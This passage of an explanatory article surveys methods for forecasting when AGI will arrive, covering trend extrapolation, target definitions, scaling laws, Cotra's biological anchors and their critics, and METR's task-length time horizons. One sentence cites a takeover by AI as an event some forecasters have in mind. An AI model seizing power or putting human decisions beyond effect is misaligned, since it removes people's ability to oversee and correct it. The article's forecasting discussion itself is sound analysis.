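# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence from machine learning trends

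## What these forecasts predict and how they are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival draw on surveys, prediction markets, judgement and the record of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs adjust themselves to data instead of following hand-written rules. Several quantities in that record have grown at fairly steady rates for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, reports that the computation used to train the largest models has risen four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A trend-based forecast extends the growth of such a quantity to estimate when it will reach the level at which the forecaster believes AGI will exist.

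The result, which forecasters call a timeline, is a probability distribution over the dates when the milestone might arrive. People often quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived.

### The arithmetic of a date

Such a forecast has five parts. The target is the event whose date the forecaster predicts, and the trend is a measured quantity that rises as AI improves. The threshold is the level of that quantity that the forecaster equates with the target. The route is the reason for expecting growth to continue, such as ever larger models, training in simulated worlds, or new data recorded by augmented reality glasses. The fifth part is the range of uncertainty around the other four.

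If the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, the date follows from school algebra. After t years the level equals today's level times the growth factor to the power t. Set that equal to the threshold, solve for t, and the result is:

date = now + log(threshold / current level) / log(yearly growth factor)

In a hypothetical example, a score is 10 today and triples every year, and AGI corresponds to a score of 1,000. The score has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log 100 divided by log 3, or about 4.2 years, so AGI arrives then.

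The threshold of 1,000 and the yearly tripling of the score are both uncertain, so the table shows the wait in years if the threshold is ten times lower or higher, and if the score doubles or quadruples each year.

| Yearly growth | Threshold 100 | Threshold 1,000 | Threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 4x | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

If each middle value has a probability of one half and each outer value one quarter, and threshold and growth are independent, the forecast becomes a distribution instead of a single date. The median wait is still 4.2 years, but there is a 19% chance that the wait is 2.1 years or less and a 6% chance that it is ten years. The distribution is lopsided because the longest wait is almost six years above the median and the shortest is only two and a half years below it.

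Real timelines are skewed the same way, often much more strongly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a tenth percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a ninetieth percentile of 2085 in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). He has since moved to much earlier dates. When a forecast has such a long late tail, its most likely year tends to fall before its median, which has caused confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

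If a quantity triples every year, setting the threshold ten times too low makes the forecast 2.1 years too early, however far off the target is. An error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally, so it shifts distant forecasts most. For example, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy. The formula gives a wait of six years, to the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by about 20 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, as it eventually does in fast-growing industries, the wait would be twelve years. The group gives the method some weight but not much, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI.

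The formula also assumes that the growth factor stays constant. Shortages of chips, money or energy could slow growth, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. For most measures of AI ability, that means a few more years, far fewer than thirty.

Different trends give different dates even for the same milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used several trends to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extending recent gains in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, put the SAR in July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated pointed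 to late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up pointed to mid-2028. The closeness of these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because so much of the recent data concerns one company, Anthropic.

### What counts as arrival

The term "AGI" covers levels of capability that may arrive decades apart. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents estimated that existing technology could do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent expected that share to reach 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50, so the last nine percentage points would take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

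Eight targets recur in these forecasts. Two come from surveys led by Katja Grace, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Two are questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and track their accuracy. The AI Futures Project defined its own versions of three more, and Sarma and colleagues describe the eighth.

| Target | Test | Physical work? | Deployment? |
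|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | The same, for every occupation | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test (posing as a person in conversation), a language puzzle test and school mathematics, and learns an Atari game | No | No |
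| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a harder Turing test, exam questions and coding problems, and can assemble a model car | Yes | No |
| Automated Coder | Replaces the entire coding staff of a leading AI company | No | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replaces the company's researchers as well | No | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
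| Transformative AI | Changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Not in itself | Yes |

*Thousands of AI Authors* reports a 2023 survey in which the forecast dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and of full automation of labour were about 70 years apart. The two should arrive close together, since a machine that can do every task can do any job made up of those tasks, so the gap cannot be explained by AI alone. The order of the questions may explain part of it. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably answer more cautiously.

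Secondary accounts add to the confusion. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also pair Grace's results with an older, easier definition of high-level machine intelligence, in which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. They disclose that language models drafted most of their RAND text. A reader who took the date from one source and the definition from another would misstate the forecast.

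The AI Futures Project largely avoids the word AGI and defines its milestones with thought experiments. An Automated Coder, placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its computing power, should get as much coding done as the company's human programmers would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also pass that test and, with a further 1% of the computing power, choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff whose members were all as good as the company's best researcher. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This test excludes in-person jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so a TED-AI could exist for years before high-level machine intelligence if robots lag behind software.

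None of the first seven targets requires anybody to use the system. The surveys require it to be cheaper than human workers, and the compute budgets of the Automated Coder and the SAR similarly limit its cost, but a machine in one company's data centre could satisfy all seven. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists from its spread into products and from its measurable effect on society. Productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. AGI could therefore arrive by 2030 and still have no large effect on jobs before 2045.

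Some people who discuss timelines have other events in mind. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says these include the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome and a visible takeover by AI.

### From image recognition to GPT-3

A short run of results led forecasters to extrapolate machine learning trends. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest in recognising the objects in photographs. Until then, researchers had designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for, but AlexNet learned its own. Forecasters concluded that larger networks and larger labelled datasets would bring further progress, though some also saw a limit. Alex Irpan, a researcher in robot learning, thought labels would hold the field back because producing ten times as many takes ten times as many people, while making a model ten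 times larger does not. He explains why he later changed his mind in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020).

AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. About two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, had predicted that superhuman play was ten years away. By December 2014 DeepMind's researchers had a network that judged Go moves well, and within a year they had combined it with an established method of searching through possible continuations. This required no new principle. Irpan concluded that experts judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have and forget that the tools improve. That seems right, but one well-known miss is weak evidence about how often experts expect progress too soon.

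Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, a network design that relates every item in a sequence to the others and runs efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once. They built it for translation, and other groups soon applied it to images, music and video. Specialised designs still did better on some of these, but Irpan did not think this mattered, because if one design can handle everything, money and effort can go into making it bigger.

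In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. It learned by predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of web pages, which nobody had to label. It could still attempt translation, programming or arithmetic when a user described the task in words. Forecasters concluded that the shortage of labels might not matter and that larger models might be able to do a wider range of tasks.

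### Scaling laws

Researchers could by then put numbers on the returns to size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's prediction error from its size and its data. The best-known version comes from a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann, which published it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a fragment of text). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much error a small model or a small dataset adds, and the exponents a and b set how quickly that extra error shrinks as N and D grow. E, A, B, a and b all come from fitting the curve to results. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training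 run, is roughly 6 times N times D, so the formula also links error to compute.

Hoffmann's team found E to be about 1.69, a about 0.34 and b about 0.28. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore divides the A term by 2.2, and multiplying the data by ten divides the B term by 1.9. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, making both changes takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss from about 1.94 to about 1.81. These returns are small, but forecasters can extrapolate them because they are regular.

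A scaling law provides an excellent trend but no threshold, so it cannot give a date for AGI on its own. The formula predicts only the loss, L. It does not show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 cannot, and nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that scaling laws have held across several orders of magnitude, but they call the relationship between loss and general intelligence unclear.

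The practical advice has changed more than the general shape of the laws. In 2020, Irpan compared two earlier laws. One implied that a language model ten times larger needs about five times the data, and the other that an image model ten times larger needs 55 times the data. Much of the disagreement arose because some researchers trained their models to the end while others stopped at a fixed budget. Hoffmann's result then showed that developers had been building models too large for the data they used. In 2024, Irpan thought this result had made AI products faster and cheaper to run but had barely changed how much ability a given amount of compute could produce.

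### Reasoning models and agents

After GPT-3, a model's loss became a less reliable guide to its ability. OpenAI gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters some extra training on examples of instructions and good responses, and it got better results than an untuned model with 175 billion. A forecaster who used only the scaling law would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Irpan credits this finding with making ChatGPT possible.

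From 2024, companies spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score for success. OpenAI's o1, released that year, learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Scores on many tests then began to rise faster, and forecasters disagreed about what this meant. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought progress might be entering a phase in which each doubling takes less time than the last, or companies might be getting a one-off gain that would fade once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute. He leaned towards the second explanation and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

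The main development of 2025 and 2026 was agents, models that work on a computer over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. Forecasters began to extrapolate the length of the tasks that agents could finish, instead of using loss or comparisons with the brain. They also began to ask whether agents were already speeding up AI research, in which case the growth factor in the formula would itself be rising. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Based mainly on that estimate, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this somewhat below half.

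### One researcher's changing dates

Irpan published his dates during this period, and he used the same target each time, a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, including physical work. With each forecast, he also guessed how much of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and how much from better ideas.

| Forecast made in | 10% by | 25% by | 50% by | 90% by | Compute / ideas |
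|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 | 50 / 50 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 | 65 / 35 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80 / 20 |

He calls these years gut feeling and did not derive them from a formula. He dislikes forecasts that estimate the brain's computing power and predict AGI when hardware matches it. But his reasons for moving the dates fit the scheme fairly well. He changed his forecast in 2020 partly to correct its spread, because the earlier version had put 40 percentage points of probability into the five years from 2045 to 2050, which he now found absurd. Learning without labels had also improved much faster than he expected, which removed an obstacle on the route to AGI. And he had underrated tools, where ten separate 1.26-fold improvements multiply to a tenfold gain without any of them needing to be a breakthrough.

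Between 2020 and 2024, Irpan made his 10% date for AGI years earlier but left his median and 90% dates unchanged. He saw two possibilities. Either scaling up current methods is enough and AGI comes fairly soon, or the field has to find new ideas, which takes a long time. Evidence that scaling is enough makes the 10% date earlier without changing the 90% date. A forecast that gave only the median would not have shown this change.

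In 2020 he had also tested himself by writing the most believable story he could in which AGI came early. In it, revenue from a useful product would pay for larger models, and research would concentrate on the few methods that scale. He thought it unlikely that so much would go right, but four years later he judged that it had. His remaining worry was data, because good public text was running out and the story now depended on models producing training material for other models.

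Forecast dates depend on how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from ideas, because the two grow at different speeds. Irpan argued that ideas depend on the size of the research community, while worldwide demand for computers pays for better hardware, so AGI comes sooner if compute matters more. The AI Futures Project reached short timelines from nearly the opposite premise, with software providing most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations. The two positions are closer than they seem, since the AI Futures Project counts computing power for experiments among the things better software requires, and Irpan called any such split a "horrid simplification".

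## Estimating how much computation AGI needs

Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive need to estimate how much computing power it requires. They have usually based this estimate on the human brain, because it is the only example of general intelligence they can study.

### Matching the brain's speed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain does about 10^13 (ten trillion) operations a second. He based this estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations researchers understood best. He plotted the speed of computers over time and expected supercomputers to reach that figure by about 2010, so he predicted human-level AI for around then. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to match in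 2023.

Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations a second before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, recounts both forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) and rejects the whole approach. A narrower explanation is that Moravec left out the computation needed for learning. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and modern neural networks get theirs through training, which takes vastly more computation than answering a question afterwards.

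### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that compared AI with how a brain is trained rather than how fast it runs. She focused on a "transformative model", a single trained model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. She asked how much computation it would take to train one with 2020 algorithms, and when some project could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains her steps in *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to the report.

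Cotra took the brain's speed from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose middle estimate was roughly 10^15 FLOP a second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). She then made several guesses at how much computation went into "training" the brain, and called them biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second, 32 years (about 10^9 seconds) comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts and partly because many AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also cut back the low end of the range, which implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model cheaply. Together, these changes raised the central figure to about 10^28 FLOP.

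At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode (a tiny worm). That gives about 10^41 FLOP.

Three neural-network anchors lie between these extremes and carry most of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computation as the brain per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). The usual ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks then gives the model's size, and scaling laws give the number of examples it must learn from. The remaining ingredient is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the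 model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, the answer comes at once. For one that learns to run a company, it might take months. Multiplying these together gives the cost of training:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra could not measure the horizon, so she used three ranges, with midpoints of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. She considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

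The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It also assumes a long horizon, because evolution gets feedback on a genetic change only over years of an animal's life.

| Anchor | Central estimate, in FLOP at 2020 efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
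| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 35%, together with the long horizon |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 35%, together with the short horizon |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The table uses the central estimates in Epoch AI's guide. Cotra herself put the short horizon nearer 10^31 and the long one nearer 10^38. She assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

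When the anchors' weights are added up, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast. The evolution anchor attracted much of the ridicule but had little influence on the median.

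### When a project could pay for it

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total gain from algorithms at a hundredfold for the anchors requiring the least computation and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor.

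The medium-horizon anchor shows how these rates produce a date. It requires a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in Cotra's model. By 2040, algorithms would be 1,000 times more efficient, the most she allowed for this anchor, and hardware 256 times cheaper, reducing the cost to about $1.2 trillion. By 2050, cheaper hardware alone would reduce it further to about $70 billion. One per cent of American GDP was already about $200 billion in 2020, so a project could afford the run somewhat before 2050.

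Across all the anchors, the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Much of the remaining 22% comes from the anchors that require the most computation. Even with every hardware and algorithm gain she allowed, $200 billion would buy only about a fiftieth of the computation the evolution anchor requires.

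Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody could afford enough computation. Cotra thought they overstated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data, testing or regulation might hold it back, and understated it in later decades, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: The "Biological Anchors" Method in a Nutshell*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, still considered Cotra's method the best available for a best-guess estimate.

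Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She now gave a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, mainly because she had lowered her threshold. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest.

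That made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as quickly as people do, which might require long-horizon training. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that AI was acquiring this ability, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. She also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar had been almost ten times too low. At the growth rates she assumed after 2025, that correction alone equals about two and a half years of growth.

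### Effective compute

Cotra's thresholds are in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so nobody can compare them directly with a later training run. Effective compute solves this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If better methods let a model reach with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^28 in 2020, its effective compute is 10^28 in 2020 terms. With C for training compute and g for the yearly gain in efficiency:

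effective compute in year t = C(t) × g^(t − reference year)

Suppose that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that training compute grows fivefold a year (the middle of the range that the RAND review reports), and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute, measured relative to 2025 algorithms, then grows fifteenfold a year. Reaching 10^30 FLOP requires a 2,000-fold increase, which takes log 2,000 / log 15 ≈ 2.8 years, until late 2027. Reaching 10^36 FLOP takes 7.9 years, until late 2032. Without any gain in efficiency, the dates would be 2029 and 2038.

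For thresholds stated at 2020 efficiency, such as Cotra's, this calculation leaves out five years of efficiency gains. Tripling each year for five years multiplies efficiency by 243, so the 2025 run was equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Counting that gain brings both dates forward by two years, so effective compute passes 10^30 FLOP in October 2025 and reaches 10^36 in late 2030.

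A factor of 243 also exceeds the hundredfold ceiling that Cotra set on gains over the whole century for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Changing her yearly rate but keeping her ceilings would therefore leave out much of the progress.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely, so the table repeats the calculation with Cotra's approximate rate, the rate in her main source, and the threefold rate that Alexander's retrospective takes from Epoch AI's data. The rates in the last two rows are assumed. Astral Codex Ten reports that apparent progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, so rates well above threefold are worth trying. Dates are in decimal years, so 2027.5 is the middle of 2027.

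| Efficiency gain per year | 10^30, counting gains from 2025 | 10^30, counting gains from 2020 | 10^36, counting gains from 2025 | 10^36, counting gains from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra, roughly) | 2029.1 | 2028.4 | 2036.4 | 2035.7 |
| 1.7x (image recognition) | 2028.6 | 2027.4 | 2035.1 | 2033.8 |
| 3x (Epoch AI's data) | 2027.8 | 2025.8 | 2032.9 | 2030.9 |
| 10x (assumed) | 2026.9 | 2024.0 | 2030.5 | 2027.5 |
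| 30x (assumed) | 2026.5 | 2023.1 | 2029.3 | 2025.9 |

The bottom row shows the problem with very high rates. If algorithms had become 30 times more efficient every year since 2020, the largest run would have passed 10^36 FLOP before the end of 2025, well beyond the medium-horizon anchor. Either AGI takes more than that, or a gain measured on one kind of task does not carry over to everything an AGI must do. A forecaster who uses such a rate has to show that it also applies to the computation AGI needs.

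At the threefold rate, effective compute reaches the short-horizon anchor in mid-2027, the medium-horizon anchor in 2029, the long-horizon anchor in 2031 and the evolution anchor in 2035. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, but their dates are only 11 years apart. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, Cotra's short-horizon anchor will have been roughly right. All these dates assume that compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which would make a training run in 2035 about ten million times larger than one in 2025.

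### Why 2050 now looks late

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating the growth of effective compute, which was about 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. She was close on spending and the price of hardware, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the actual figure was nearer 200%.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, whereas nobody had yet built a transformative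 model to improve. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Alexander blames the choice of evidence, since image recognition was by then an easy task with less room for improvement than the most advanced AI. That explains most of the error, but about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from Cotra's decision to go below the study's rate of 1.7.

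Using better numbers in the model changes its forecast substantially. Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. In Crox's data, training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. That slower growth would delay reaching 10^36 FLOP by about ten months in the worked example.

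The new date matches what many forecasters now believe, but this agreement does not test the model, because AGI has not arrived. Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after its release, changing the values he disagreed with and getting a median of around 2030. One critic asked why he did not admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already think. Both dates came from the same equations, so each is only as well supported as the parameters used to produce it.

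Two other critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the continued fall in hardware prices, and briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, objected that she had entered the efficiency rate and the hardware trend as single values. A range for each would have given more probability to early dates. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s, and they want independent teams to challenge the assumptions and compare the predictions with events.

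### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors applies whatever parameters are chosen. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. The brain is a single data point about what evolution needed, and evolution worked very differently from an engineer.

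Yudkowsky argues mainly by analogy with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will use 20 watts, or that it should have appeared once computers could draw that much power. People dismiss this idea because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they need seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

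Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed mind could manage with less computation than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. It can imitate parallel work by taking the parts in turn, but slow parallel hardware can't imitate a long chain of steps in the same time. How much less computation a mind would need depends on a design nobody has, so this argument gives no date either.

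Karnofsky replied that AI performance has improved steadily with more computation, and that AI began to succeed at vision and speech recognition when its computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If electricity use had shown the same pattern, and nothing better were available to measure, he would have been interested in a forecast based on it. This seems a fair answer to the analogy. It shows that computation is useful to track, though it gives little support for any particular threshold.

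His other reply was that Cotra's figures mainly provide a rough upper bound. Once a project can afford to train AI by brute force, somebody will probably do so or have already found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if brute force works at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3 would stop improving it at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which counts against his suspicion, but developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so they never tested scaling alone.

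If the report's date of 2050 is read as an upper bound, it provides no evidence against AGI in 2030. Karnofsky accepted this, and said that people who expected AGI sooner for other reasons had no need to change their minds. Cotra, however, had offered 2050 as a rough central estimate because she judged, separately from the calculation, that the reasons for going earlier and later more or less cancelled out.

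Alexander defended the model in another way in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so a better Go program just uses less computation to do something already possible. Alexander argued that any new approach to AI likewise counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra had included. This keeps the equation valid but makes the forecast less reliable, because past gains in image recognition are a poor guide to the future rate of algorithmic progress if it covers everything from minor improvements to a complete change of method.

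Since 2020, the efficiency of familiar methods has risen faster than Cotra assumed, without a complete change of method. Yudkowsky has so far been wrong about the need for something new, but he identified the growth of knowledge as the term forecasters could not estimate, and it is the term Cotra got most wrong.

### Byrnes and the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the lifetime anchor, which gives the lowest estimate of the computation needed, deserves more attention. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he asks what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks and researchers eventually worked it out. He does not fully endorse these assumptions, and Cotra had rejected them. If they hold, he thinks there is over a 25% chance that training AGI would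 cost less than $10 million, and also over a 25% chance that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% because it would require AI that learns much more efficiently than scaling laws suggest, and because it implied that a rich company could already have trained a transformative model. Byrnes replies that scaling laws for one kind of algorithm need not apply to another, and that no company can train such a model until someone discovers the right algorithm.

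He also rejects the factor of 1,000 that Cotra added for human inefficiency. Byrnes argues that Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP a second was already an estimate of what a computer would need, so the extra factor counts the same inefficiency twice. He thinks the true factor is below one. A computer can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which takes far longer. Copying the brain neuron by neuron would be like simulating the calculator, whereas someone who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly.

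Experience so far bears on the lifetime anchor in three different forms:

- **The raw figure with existing methods.** This has failed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, a tenth of the raw figure of 10^24. Google's language model PaLM passed it in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10^24, and the 2025 run in the worked example used 500 times the raw figure. None of this produced AGI.
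- **Cotra's adjusted figure.** The 2025 run used only a twentieth of 10^28 FLOP in actual operations. In effective compute, with algorithms improving threefold a year, it used 12 times as much. Even at Cotra's slower rate, a run five times larger in 2026 would pass the figure. Her central estimate for this anchor therefore looks too low, but it was the middle of a wide range, and the effects of a transformative model would take time to show.
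- **Byrnes's version.** No training run with existing methods can count against it, because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has tried.

That last point makes Byrnes's scenario hard to refute and its timing almost impossible to predict. If he is right, computers have been powerful enough for AGI for years, and its arrival now depends on a new idea. He estimates that it would take three to six years to get from that idea to mature systems, based partly on the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2. But we can't use trends in computation to predict when someone will have the idea.

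Forecasters can also estimate a threshold in effective compute without basing it on the human brain. The AI Futures Project does this for its Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

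## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

The AI Futures Project's extrapolation uses time horizons, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Most AI tests can't track long trends, because models soon score close to 100% and those scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that follows. Time horizons avoid this problem because tasks of any difficulty can be measured in hours of human work. Second Thoughts' newsletter article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that on METR's first chart, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of about two seconds and the best model of early 2025 had one of about 50 minutes. The article warns against reading the chart as a forecast of AGI.

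### From tasks to a trend line

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. One of the longest is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, with 3,000 words of instructions. People took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

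METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR then connects a model to software that lets it run commands and read the output, and the model attempts each task six times.

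The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

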